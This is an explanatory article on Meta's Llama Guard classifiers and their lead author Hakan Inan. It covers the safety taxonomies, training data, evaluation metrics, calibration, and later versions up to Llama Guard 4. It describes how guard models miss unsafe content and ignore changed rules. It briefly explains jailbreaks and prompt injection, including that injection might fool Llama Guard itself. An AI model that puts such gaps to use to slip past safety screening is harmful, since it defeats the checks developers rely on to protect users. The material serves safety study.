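# Hakan Inan and Llama Guard, Meta's Model for Screening Chatbot Prompts and Responses

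## Hakan Inan, Purple Llama and the need for a separate safety check

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta released in December 2023 to screen conversations between people and chatbots. It labels a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe, and if the text is unsafe, it also gives the kind of risk from a list of six. A developer runs it alongside the chatbot and decides how to act on the label, for example by blocking the message, sending a stock reply or alerting a person. A separate model that does this job is called a guard model, or in Meta's phrase an "input-output safeguard". Meta has since released successors, including Llama Guard 4.

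Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced the model in *Llama Guard*. Hakan Inan is the first of the paper's eleven authors, all from Meta's generative AI group, and is the contact for correspondence. The authors do not say who did which part of the work, so credit for the design and responsibility for the arguments behind it belong to all eleven.

### Inan's research before Llama Guard

Inan came to language models from electrical engineering. *Hakan Inan*, an old and undated personal page at Stanford University, describes a first degree from Middle East Technical University and doctoral work on software for neuroscience. The work used recordings from calcium imaging, which captures the activity of many neurons at once in awake animals. *Robust Estimation of Neural Signals in Calcium Imaging* (Inan, Erdogdu and Schnitzer, 2017) addresses how to pick out single neurons when other sources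 contaminate the image.

Inan's first paper on language dates from the same years. Neural language models of the time kept two large tables of numbers, one for turning each incoming word into a vector and one for scoring every word in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next word. Training treated the two as unrelated. Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, changed the training objective to give partial credit for words similar to the right one, and showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, this pulls the two tables toward a common structure. A model can therefore use one table for both jobs, which removes many parameters. Models built this way achieved the best results then known on the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus. Press and Wolf concurrently found by experiment that one table could serve both purposes, but did not provide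 the theory.

Inan co-wrote a paper on candidate search for recruiters, *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018), before publishing work on digital assistants at Facebook, as Meta was then named. *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (Arun, Batra and colleagues, 2020) describes very small models, of about two megabytes, trained to phrase replies about weather, reminders, time and alarms. The production system already had a separate check on the model's output. A program compared the structure of each generated reply with that of the data it was supposed to express, and if the two did not match, the assistant used a reply that a person had written in advance. *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering* (Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021) covers voice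 assistants that answer in natural sentences, and ways to measure how often their answers contradict the source text.

*Structured Summarization* (Inan, Rungta and Mehdad, 2022) is closest in technique to Llama Guard. The task was to divide a long document or meeting transcript into sections and give each a title. The usual method applied a yes-or-no classifier to every sentence to predict whether a section ended there. The three researchers instead had a model write the answer as text, in a string of sentence numbers such as "31 | 410 | 680". On 727,746 Wikipedia articles, split into training and test sets, the written answers were nearly as accurate as the classifier's (an error of 15.8 against 15.4, where lower is better). The error fell to 15.0 when the model also wrote the titles in the same string. A well-trained model produced malformed output only about 0.1% of the time. Llama Guard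 applies the same general idea to safety by writing its verdict as text.

Inan then worked on Llama 2, the family of open models that Meta released in July 2023 and from which it built Llama Guard. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists Inan under "Contributors", separately from the leaders and the "Core Contributors".

The evidence that one person wrote all of these papers is good, though stronger for some papers than others. The 2016 and 2017 papers list the same Stanford address, the 2020 and 2021 papers share a Facebook address, and the 2022 and 2023 papers share a Meta address and a co-author, Rashi Rungta. The link between the Stanford and Meta work is dblp's *Hakan Inan*, a computer science bibliography page that lists all of the papers under one name. The most recent mention found is in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public material on Meta's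 Llama 4 models, which includes Inan in a very long list of contributors. This credits Inan with work on Llama but does not establish where Inan works now. Searches found no current job, and no interview, talk or essay in which Inan gives personal views on AI risk.

### Why the moderation tools of 2023 did not suit chatbots

A company can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals sometimes fail, and users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around them. Meta's guide to responsible use of Llama 2 recommended that products also screen all of the model's inputs and outputs. Some ready-made moderation tools already existed. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored online comments for toxicity and insults, and OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud service each offered a moderation service. Inan and colleagues raised four objections to using these tools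 for the screening.

The tools did not distinguish between users' messages and chatbots' replies. Users mostly ask for information and help, and chatbots mostly provide it, so the same subject can call for different judgements on each side. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may just be careful, but a reply that explains how to fill a room with the resulting gas would be unsafe. Inan and colleagues therefore treated prompt classification (is the user's message unsafe?) and response classification (is the chatbot's answer unsafe?) as two tasks, and believed they were the first to do so. The two public datasets they later used to test Llama Guard cover only the user's side.

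Each tool also enforced a fixed policy. A safety policy consists of a taxonomy, which lists the risk categories, and risk guidelines, which define what is safe and unsafe in each category. Azure's service had four categories (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm). Perspective had six, all for abusive language. Neither had a category for illegal drugs or weapons, which matter much more for a chatbot that can give instructions than for a comment section. A fixed policy also can't suit both a wine merchant's chatbot and a school's, which need different rules on alcohol.

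Third, developers could use the tools only through an API, which sends text to the provider's servers and returns scores. They could not retrain the model for their own purposes, and they depended on a service whose capacity the provider controlled. Lastly, the models behind the tools were small by 2023 standards, which the authors believed made them less capable.

The second and third objections are solid because anyone can check them against the products. The objection about size is weaker. Small models are cheap and fast, which matters a lot when every message and answer has to be checked, and Inan and colleagues themselves built on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, with seven billion parameters, to keep costs down. A developer could also avoid most of these objections by describing a policy to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and asking it to judge the user's messages or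 the chatbot's answers. This still meant depending on an outside company's API. Inan and colleagues included GPT-4 in their comparisons.

Their answer to the fixed policy was to make the policy part of the input. Llama Guard receives the categories and their descriptions together with the conversation, so a developer can change them without building a new model. There are three ways to do this, and they differ in effort:

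- Zero-shot prompting gives the model the new categories by name, or by name and description, and nothing else.
- Few-shot prompting adds some worked examples, in this case two to four for each category, a mix of unsafe messages and safe ones that are easy to mistake for unsafe. The model's parameters stay as they were; the examples are simply part of the text it reads.
- Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, and it does change the parameters. Meta made Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, and a developer with enough labelled data can fine-tune Llama Guard again.

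Only the last of these requires access to the model itself, which is why the form of the release mattered.

### The Purple Llama launch

Meta published Llama Guard on December 7, 2023 as part of a larger project called Purple Llama. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) described the project as a collection of open safety tools and tests that would "level the playing field" for developers who build on generative AI. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and purple means the two working together. Llama models had been downloaded more than 100 million times by then, and many of the people building on them had no safety department.

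The other half of the first release was CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Meta named many intended partners, including Google Cloud, Microsoft, Nvidia and the industry consortium MLCommons. Later versions of Llama Guard followed MLCommons' list of hazards.

Meta promised that the parts of Purple Llama would be "licensed permissively" for research and commercial use. Llama Guard's open weights met the objection about APIs, since anyone could download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it.

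Meta released Llama Guard without its training data. Meta's announcement described that data as "a mix of publicly-available datasets", which is true of only one part. According to Inan and colleagues, the user messages came from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic, but an internal Llama model wrote the responses, and Meta's in-house red team supplied the labels. The researchers announced the release of the weights and code but did not mention releasing the 13,997 labelled examples. Outsiders could therefore test the model but could not inspect the labels it learned from. They also could not inspect Meta's own test set, which is a random quarter of those examples.

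The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that Llama Guard was in effect an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service. He was disappointed that Purple Llama offered so little against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. The criticism had some merit, because Llama Guard sorts content by subject, and an injected instruction to forward someone's email need not mention a dangerous subject. Inan and colleagues also warned that prompt injection might work on Llama Guard itself.

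### How to measure a guard model

A guard model can fail by letting unsafe text through or by flagging harmless text, and a single percentage of correct answers doesn't distinguish between the two. If 10 of 100 messages are unsafe, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 unsafe messages.

Now take a classifier that flags 12 of the 100 messages, of which 8 really are unsafe. Four measures describe how it did:

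- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly unsafe: 8 of 12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot earn a high F1 with one good score and one bad one.
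- The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

In the experience of Arun and colleagues, every reply that failed their assistants' output check was wrong, so the check had perfect precision. Its recall was imperfect, because a faulty reply could still pass.

Whether a false positive rate of 4.4% is low enough depends on how rare unsafe messages are. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, screens 100,000 messages of which only 100 are unsafe, it catches 80 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags about 4,440 safe ones. Precision drops from 0.67 to below 0.02. Most people who use an ordinary chatbot are not asking for anything dangerous, so a guard model that does well on a test set full of unsafe messages can still be a nuisance in a product.

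All of these figures belong to one setting of the classifier. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 for each message, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as unsafe. The example might continue like this, with the 12 flagged messages in the middle row:

| Threshold | Flagged | Truly unsafe among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
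| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 16.7% |

A children's tutoring service might prefer the bottom row, and a tool for crime novelists the top one. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). A perfect classifier scores 1. One that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of unsafe items in the data, which is 0.10 in this example but about 0.48 for the prompts that Meta collected for Llama Guard. The same AUPRC on two datasets can therefore reflect quite different improvements over chance.

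Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC as their main measure because it favours no particular threshold and leaves that choice to the developer. However, it does not measure how the model behaves at the chosen threshold. It also requires a score for each message. Azure's service returned a severity grade from 0 to 6 and GPT-4 gave only a verdict, so they compared those two with Llama Guard on precision, recall and F1.

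## How the original Llama Guard classifies a conversation

Developers can give Llama Guard their own safety policy, but Inan and colleagues needed one to train it on, so they wrote a policy with six categories, which they call a sample taxonomy. No standard list of chatbot risks existed at the time, and theirs only had to be broad enough to show that the method works. Meta cautions in the model card that the list does not necessarily match the company's internal policies.

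### The six categories and their guidelines

The categories carry the codes O1 to O6. For each one, the guidelines list what a chatbot "should not" do and what it "can" do. The full wording is in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a documentation page for developers. In condensed form:

| Category | Unsafe | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| O1: Violence and Hate | Helping with or encouraging violence; slurs and demeaning remarks about people for traits such as race, religion or disability | Information about violence and discrimination, including historical events |
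| O2: Sexual Content | Erotic conversation; encouraging sexual activity | Sex education and advice on sexual health |
| O3: Criminal Planning | Helping with, encouraging or condoning crimes such as theft, kidnapping or financial crime | Explaining how crimes happen, without enough detail to serve as a roadmap |
| O4: Guns and Illegal Weapons | Helping with, encouraging or condoning weapons crimes | Discussing firearms and the arguments for and against owning them |
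| O5: Regulated or Controlled Substances | Encouraging or helping with the trafficking or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or cannabis | General information on effects, chemistry and manufacture, short of step-by-step instructions |
| O6: Self-Harm | Encouraging or romanticising self-harm; describing methods | Statistics and other general information |

In most categories, a chatbot may discuss a subject but should not help someone act on it. For example, it can explain how burglars choose houses, but it should not plan a burglary. For crimes and weapons, the guidelines emphasize cases where the person has indicated they may act on the answer.

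The rule on self-harm is much stricter. If a user expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, any answer that does not link to appropriate health resources is unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. This is the only category in which an answer can be unsafe because of what it leaves out. Applying the rule requires reading the user's message as well as the answer.

Some definitions in the paper differ from the text given to the model. In the paper, helping people to consume alcohol or tobacco is a violation only if the consumption is illegal. Meta's prompt omits this condition, so read literally, it prohibits a wine merchant's chatbot from recommending a bottle. The paper also limits Criminal Planning to crimes that no other category covers, and the prompt omits that limit too. A human moderator would probably guess what Meta meant, but a model that should judge only by the text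 it is given might not.

### From the guidelines to a verdict

A complete input to Llama Guard has four parts:

- The type of task. The opening line sets the job, which is to check for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
- The guidelines, as a numbered list of categories with their descriptions.
- The conversation, which may be one exchange or several.
- The output format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas.

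Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that advises stealing one from the zoo. For prompt classification, the input contains only the user's question, because Meta instructs developers to leave out the chatbot's answer. None of the six categories covers a question about buying an animal, so the right output is "safe". For response classification, the instructions refer to "Agent" instead of "User", and the conversation includes both messages. The answer encourages theft, so the right output is "unsafe", followed by "O3" for Criminal Planning. The same model performs both tasks, and only the wording of the instructions determines which one it performs.

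Suppose a developer deletes Criminal Planning from the guidelines and changes nothing else. The correct label for the same advice is then "safe", because the model should consider only the categories it has received, and none of the other five covers theft. If the model still applied deleted categories, developers could not adjust the policy. For example, a company that makes a writing tool for crime novelists might remove Criminal Planning so that the model doesn't flag every heist.

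### The score behind the verdict

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then choosing one. For Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so its first output token gives the whole binary verdict, and the probabilities at that step show how strongly the model favours it.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual calculation. If u and s are the raw numbers that the model assigns to "unsafe" and "safe", then

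score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

For example, if u = 3 and s = 1, the score is 0.88. A developer compares this score with a threshold.

The score is good for ranking messages, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that a message is unsafe. Liu and colleagues compared the confidence of several guard models with how often they were right. For the original Llama Guard, the gap averaged 28.5 percentage points across seven sets of user messages and 22.7 points across four sets of chatbot answers. It was usually overconfident, and on the set of user messages that the researchers examined most closely, most of its verdicts had a confidence above 90%. AUPRC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer can't set the threshold at 0.9 and expect nine out of ten flagged messages to be unsafe, and would do better to choose a threshold by testing on their own conversations.

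Liu and colleagues also found that the user's message affects how Llama Guard classifies the response, even though the instructions imply that the two tasks are separate. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe user messages, replaced every chatbot answer with a blank space, and ran response classification. A blank answer can hardly break a rule, except perhaps the one on self-harm. Yet Llama Guard's average probability for "safe" was 62% when the user's message was safe and only 29% when it was unsafe. This effect could lead the model to flag a good refusal of a dangerous request.

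The second line lists category codes without a score for each category. To get these scores, a developer runs the model once per category, with only that category in the guidelines, and reads the first-token score each time. The tiger advice would need six runs, and its score should be high in the run that lists Criminal Planning and low in the other five. This one-against-all test is quite demanding, because instructions for making a bomb should count as safe in the run that lists only Sexual Content.

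### The training data

Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message from each conversation in Anthropic's harmlessness research. Meta's internal Llama model wrote new answers, some cooperating and some refusing. The red team then labeled the message and the answer in each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. It also discarded badly formatted pairs, which left 13,997. Inan and colleagues used about 10,500 of these for training and the rest as Meta's test set.

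Meta describes the data a little differently in the model card. According to the card, the messages also include examples from in-house red teaming, the team used jailbreaking techniques to draw out bad answers, and the training set alone has about 13,000 examples. The two accounts are not fully consistent, and nobody outside Meta can tell which is right without the data.

The categories are very uneven:

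| Label | User messages | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Criminal Planning accounts for 58% of the unsafe messages and self-harm for 1.3%. If the random split kept these proportions, the training set had fewer than 70 user messages about self-harm and the test set only about two dozen. That is very little training data for the category with the most demanding rule, and with so few test messages, a handful of mistakes would change the score a lot.

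Unsafe messages are also far more common in the data than in ordinary use. Almost half of the messages are unsafe, whereas Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 7.1% of their sample of real messages to the open chatbot Vicuna as toxic. All of the fine-tuning data was in English, and according to the Llama Guard paper, each example consisted of one message and one answer. Llama Guard can read longer conversations, but it was not fine-tuned on them.

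Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for 500 steps, about one pass through the training data, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### How the model learns to use the guidelines

If every training example had listed the same six categories in the same order, the model could have learned to label advice on stealing a tiger "unsafe, O3" without using the guidelines. Deleting Criminal Planning from the guidelines would then have had no effect.

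Inan and colleagues therefore varied the guidelines between examples. In some, they removed categories that the text did not violate. The tiger advice is still unsafe if Sexual Content and Self-Harm are removed from the list. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers and changed the expected output to match, so Criminal Planning might be O3 in one example and O5 in another. The right answer now depended on the list as well as the conversation, so the model had to check which categories were included and how they were numbered.

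They did not publish a comparison with a model trained without these alterations, but their one-against-all results are good indirect evidence that Llama Guard uses the list. Its AUPRC for self-harm in user messages was 0.842 on Meta's own test set. A model that detected unsafe messages perfectly but did not use the list could not separate self-harm from the other dangers, and would score about 0.01. The gap is smaller for Criminal Planning because that category is so common. Llama Guard scored 0.927, and such a model would score about 0.58.

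The alterations varied the presence and order of six familiar categories. The paper describes none that changed the content of a rule, for instance by forbidding theft from shops but allowing it from zoos. A model could do well on such training by recognising the headings and paying little attention to the descriptions under them.

The training set in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reorders rules and changes their labels. It adds examples in which the conversation stays the same but a permission, threshold or exception changes, so the right verdict depends on the details of the rule. It has 10,939 examples, about as many as Llama Guard's, with policies of one to 100 rules.

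Researchers have since run the equivalent of the tiger test on other models, with fairly poor results. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that took unsafe conversations and removed only the violated rules from the policy, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues built specifically for user-written policies (*DynaGuard*, 2025), switched in only 36%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports 44.5% for a third model, LPG-4B. None of these experiments included the original Llama Guard, but they suggest that even models with much more varied training have trouble adjusting when a rule is deleted.

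### Adapting to other policies

Inan and colleagues tested whether prompting could adapt Llama Guard to a different policy, using a public OpenAI dataset of 1,680 user messages labelled under OpenAI's moderation policy. With its original six categories in the input, Llama Guard had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.837. With OpenAI's categories and short descriptions instead, it reached 0.847. Adding worked examples raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation service.

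The examples clearly helped, and adding them took almost no work compared with retraining. But the experiment is weak evidence that the model can follow a new policy. Llama Guard scored 0.837 before it had seen any of OpenAI's categories. The new descriptions added just 0.010 and the examples another 0.025. The two policies overlap heavily, since both cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so a model that ignored the change of policy would have scored almost as well.

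Llama Guard scored lower on individual categories than on the overall safe-or-unsafe decision. OpenAI's policy separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which Llama Guard's policy groups under one heading. OpenAI's policy also has categories for harassment, graphic violence and sexual content involving minors, which Llama Guard's guidelines don't specifically address. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

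A second experiment tested how well Llama Guard adapts through further training. It used ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 messages, half of them for training. Lin and colleagues had labeled each message toxic or non-toxic and separately marked jailbreak attempts. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training half. Llama Guard did better with equal amounts of data, and it needed only 20% of the training half, or about 1,000 messages, to match Llama 2 trained on all of it.

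This result is useful for a developer who has to pay people to label data, but the source of Llama Guard's advantage is less clear. Without further training, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat, while Llama 2 produced only malformed output, which the researchers scored as zero. Some of the advantage must therefore come from practice in answering "safe" or "unsafe" at all, and some probably comes from general knowledge of what harmful messages look like. The experiment doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't test whether the model follows written rules, because fine-tuning teaches the new policy through labelled examples.

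Both datasets cover subjects close to those Llama Guard was trained on. A business may want very different rules, such as a ban on offering discounts, and the evidence on how the model handles these comes from later versions. Hoover and colleagues wrote 543 test conversations with policies of this sort and gave the rules to Llama Guard 3 as a custom category. Its F1 was 13.1%, compared with an average of 72.1% on six ordinary safety tests. The policies were long, with a median of ten rules, and many violations developed over several turns, so unfamiliar subject matter was not the only difficulty.

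In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a task outside content moderation. They asked it whether cases complied with legal and platform rules, then deleted the rule, swapped it for an unrelated one or reversed its obligations. The verdict changed only about 1% of the time. With the correct rule, its accuracy was 51%, barely better than chance, because it answered "compliant" to nearly everything. General-purpose models were right in at least 90% of the same cases, although their verdicts also seldom changed with the rule. Sadhu and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's failure to a mismatch between the task and its training. They also cut each rule to 300 characters, which may have removed the relevant part. The result is a reason not to use Llama Guard to check legal compliance, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model handles a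 change to a content policy, such as tighter rules on alcohol.

Meta's advice to developers is consistent with these findings. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, an online discussion from May 2024, the user celmore25 described a rule against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan. A customer in the test conversation asked about Goldman Sachs, and the model returned "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the model's ability to generalise could still be limited for categories so unlike ordinary content moderation. The original rule had given an "unsafe" score of 0.020. Naming some competitors and forbidding any mention of them raised the score to 0.148, which is still far below 0.5 but enough to flag the conversation if a developer had set a low threshold. The first remedy the team member listed was fine-tuning the model on the developer's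 own categories.

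## How Llama Guard changed from version 2 to version 4

Meta widened Llama Guard's default policy and advised developers with unusual rules to fine-tune the model themselves. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it replaced the six original categories with a list from an industry consortium, then added support for other languages, tool use and images, and shrank one version to fit on a phone.

| Version | Released | Base model | Categories | Languages | Input |
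|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 11 | None listed | Text |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | Eight | Text, including search and code-interpreter use |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 13 | Several | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2-Vision, 11 billion | 13 | English for prompts with images | Text and one image |
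| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut to 12 billion | 14 | Eight for text, English with images | Text and several images |

### Llama Guard 2 and the MLCommons hazard taxonomy

In 2023 every moderation service had its own policy, so each classifier tended to look best on test data labelled under its own rules. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common list of 13 hazard categories. Two of its co-authors, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine of Meta, had also co-written the Llama Guard paper.

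Meta adopted 11 of the 13 categories almost immediately. Featherless AI's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B*, a hosting service's listing, dates Llama Guard 2 to April 17, 2024, the day after news of the MLCommons benchmark. The new list split some of the old categories and merged others:

- Violence and Hate became two categories, Violent Crimes and Hate.
- Sexual Content remained, but Sex-Related Crimes and Child Sexual Exploitation now had categories of their own.
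- Most of Criminal Planning went into Non-Violent Crimes, which also absorbed drugs and ordinary firearms. A new category, Indiscriminate Weapons, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives.
- Self-Harm grew to include disordered eating. The definition in Meta's *Llama Guard 2*, a documentation page, no longer requires an answer to someone at risk to link to health resources.
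- Specialized Advice, Privacy and Intellectual Property were new.

Meta left out defamation and elections because a classifier can't judge them without current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true.

A shared list lets a developer use the same definitions to test a chatbot and to screen its messages. In principle, it also makes results from different companies easier to compare. But a general standard fits some products badly. Meta's default text forbids "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". Read literally, that rule would flag a good answer from a clinic's chatbot, so the clinic would have to rewrite or delete the rule.

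Meta also adopted the standard very early, when Vidgen and colleagues had written tests for only seven of the 13 hazards and warned against using that version to assess real systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper on version 1.0 of the benchmark, lists 12 hazards, with elections now part of specialized advice. Llama Guard 4 came out after that paper but kept elections as a separate category.

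According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), the trial benchmark used Llama Guard to judge chatbots' answers. This was somewhat circular, because if a company also screens its chatbot with Llama Guard, any harmful answer the model can't recognise will pass both checks. For version 1.0 of the benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues used several fine-tuned models together and had people check a small share of the verdicts.

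Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on the first model's examples, with new labels, and added a new kind of example. According to *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, a page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face that reproduces Meta's model card, Llama 2 70B took an existing conversation and wrote a different policy that would flip the correct label. These examples changed what a rule said, not just whether it appeared or where it was in the list. Meta did not measure the separate effect of these examples. Llama Guard 2 missed a question about a competitor in the JP Morgan test, so the training did not enable it to follow every new rule.

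On Meta's test set, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.915, against 0.665 for the first version. That gap overstates the improvement, because the test used categories that the first version wasn't trained on and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The gap in AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was smaller (0.974 against 0.854).

The results by category are more worrying. Llama Guard 2 missed 26% to 28% of unsafe answers involving indiscriminate weapons, child exploitation, sex crimes and self-harm, which are among the most serious hazards on the list, compared with only 4% for violent crimes and 6% for privacy violations. The scoring was lenient, since Meta counted an unsafe answer as caught even if the model gave the wrong category.

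Meta also tested its own advice on fine-tuning by training Llama Guard 2 further on BeaverTails, a public dataset whose policy counts more answers as unsafe than the model's does. This raised its F1 score on BeaverTails from 0.736 to 0.852, but the false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%.

### Llama Guard 3: more languages and tool use

Llama 3.1 could work in several languages, search the web and write code for a program to run, so the guard model had to handle those uses too. Meta released Llama Guard 3-8B with Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, according to the directory page *Llama Guard 3* on There's AI For That. Llama Guard 3-8B covers English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

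Llama Guard 3 covers all 13 MLCommons hazards, including defamation and elections, which version 2 left out. Meta had not solved the problem that kept those two out. In its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta still warns that they and intellectual property may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a lot. Meta also added a fourteenth category of its own, Code Interpreter Abuse, which covers code that tries to overload a computer, break out of its isolated environment, or gain privileges it shouldn't have.

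For this category, Meta had one language model write safe and unsafe requests and another, which had no safety training, write code that complied with them. For search, Llama 3 answered questions using results from the Brave search engine. Meta also collected harmless requests that chatbots often refuse by mistake, to reduce false positives.

On English answers, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4.0%, compared with 0.877 and 8.1% for Llama Guard 2 on the same test. Three months earlier, Meta had reported 0.915 and 4.0% for the same Llama Guard 2 model on a different test, so scores from different model cards are not directly comparable.

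Results in the other languages were mixed. F1 ranged from 0.834 in Thai to 0.943 in French. Compared with Llama Guard 2, it improved most in Italian (from 0.681 to 0.873) and did not improve in Spanish. The false positive rate was higher than Llama Guard 2's in French (3.6%, up from 1.2%), Portuguese and Spanish. Meta emphasises "much lower false positive rates" in its summary, which is true of English and of the comparison with GPT-4.

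Llama Guard 3 improved most at screening tool use, where Llama Guard 2 had done poorly. In the code-interpreter test, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 67% of the safe examples, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.5%. In the search test, the rate fell from 28.4% to 17.4%, still about one safe example in six.

### How Meta fitted a guard model on a phone

An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. Meta therefore released a one-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.2. It covers the 13 hazards, but Meta advises developers to use the larger model for code-interpreter abuse. The smaller model still takes up 2.8 gigabytes. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues describe how they reduced that to 440 megabytes in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024).

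Part of the problem was a technique that Inan had helped to justify in 2016. Llama 3.2 1B uses one table of numbers both to read words and to choose them, which keeps it to about 1.2 billion parameters. The phone software did not support this sharing and needed a second copy of the table, which brought the total to 1.5 billion. The researchers then made four cuts:

1. They removed whole layers and parts of others. To choose the layers, they measured how similar each layer's output was to its input, because a layer that changes little contributes little. The model went from 16 layers to 12. Within the remaining layers, they kept the 6,400 most active of 8,192 neurons. This left 2.1 gigabytes.
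2. They stored most weights in 4 bits instead of 16, so that each weight could take only 16 values. Weights in groups of 256 share a scale, which is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.5. Each weight is then divided by the scale and rounded to a whole number from −8 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.75, the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which the phone reads back as 0.2. The researchers trained the model with this rounding in place so that it could adapt to the errors. The size fell to 0.9 gigabytes.
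3. They also rounded the table for reading words to 4 bits. Accuracy hardly changed, so this needed no special training. The size was now 0.5 gigabytes.
4. They cut the table for choosing words from about 128,000 entries to 20. A guard model only ever writes "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 and four symbols for formatting and ending its answer. This saved another 131 megabytes.

The last cut is possible only because a guard model has so little to write. A chatbot needs its whole vocabulary.

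To recover lost accuracy, the researchers used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities as well as its final answers. This raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model was Llama Guard 3-8B according to the paper's section on distillation, but Llama Guard 2 according to its introduction.

On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed model took at most 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and generated at least 30 tokens a second. The initial delay matters more than the speed because the first token is the verdict. A delay that long before a reply appears is noticeable, but the conversation never has to leave the phone.

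In English, the compressed model was slightly better than the ordinary 1B version, with an F1 of 0.904 against 0.899. The researchers report an equal or higher F1 in five of eight other languages, but their table shows this in only four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese). They also claim better false positive rates in five of the eight, but in the table the rate is unchanged in two and higher in the other six. In German it more than doubled, from 6% to 13.5%. Where a server is available, the 8B model is the better choice, since its false positive rate in English is less than half that of the compressed model.

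### From one image to several

A text classifier can't judge a question such as "how do I buy this?" if "this" is in a photo. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's first version that reads images as well as text. The model accepts one image with each prompt and judges the two together. Its privacy rule is stricter than that of the text models. If someone asks who a person in a photo is, any attempt to identify them counts as unsafe, even if the answer is wrong.

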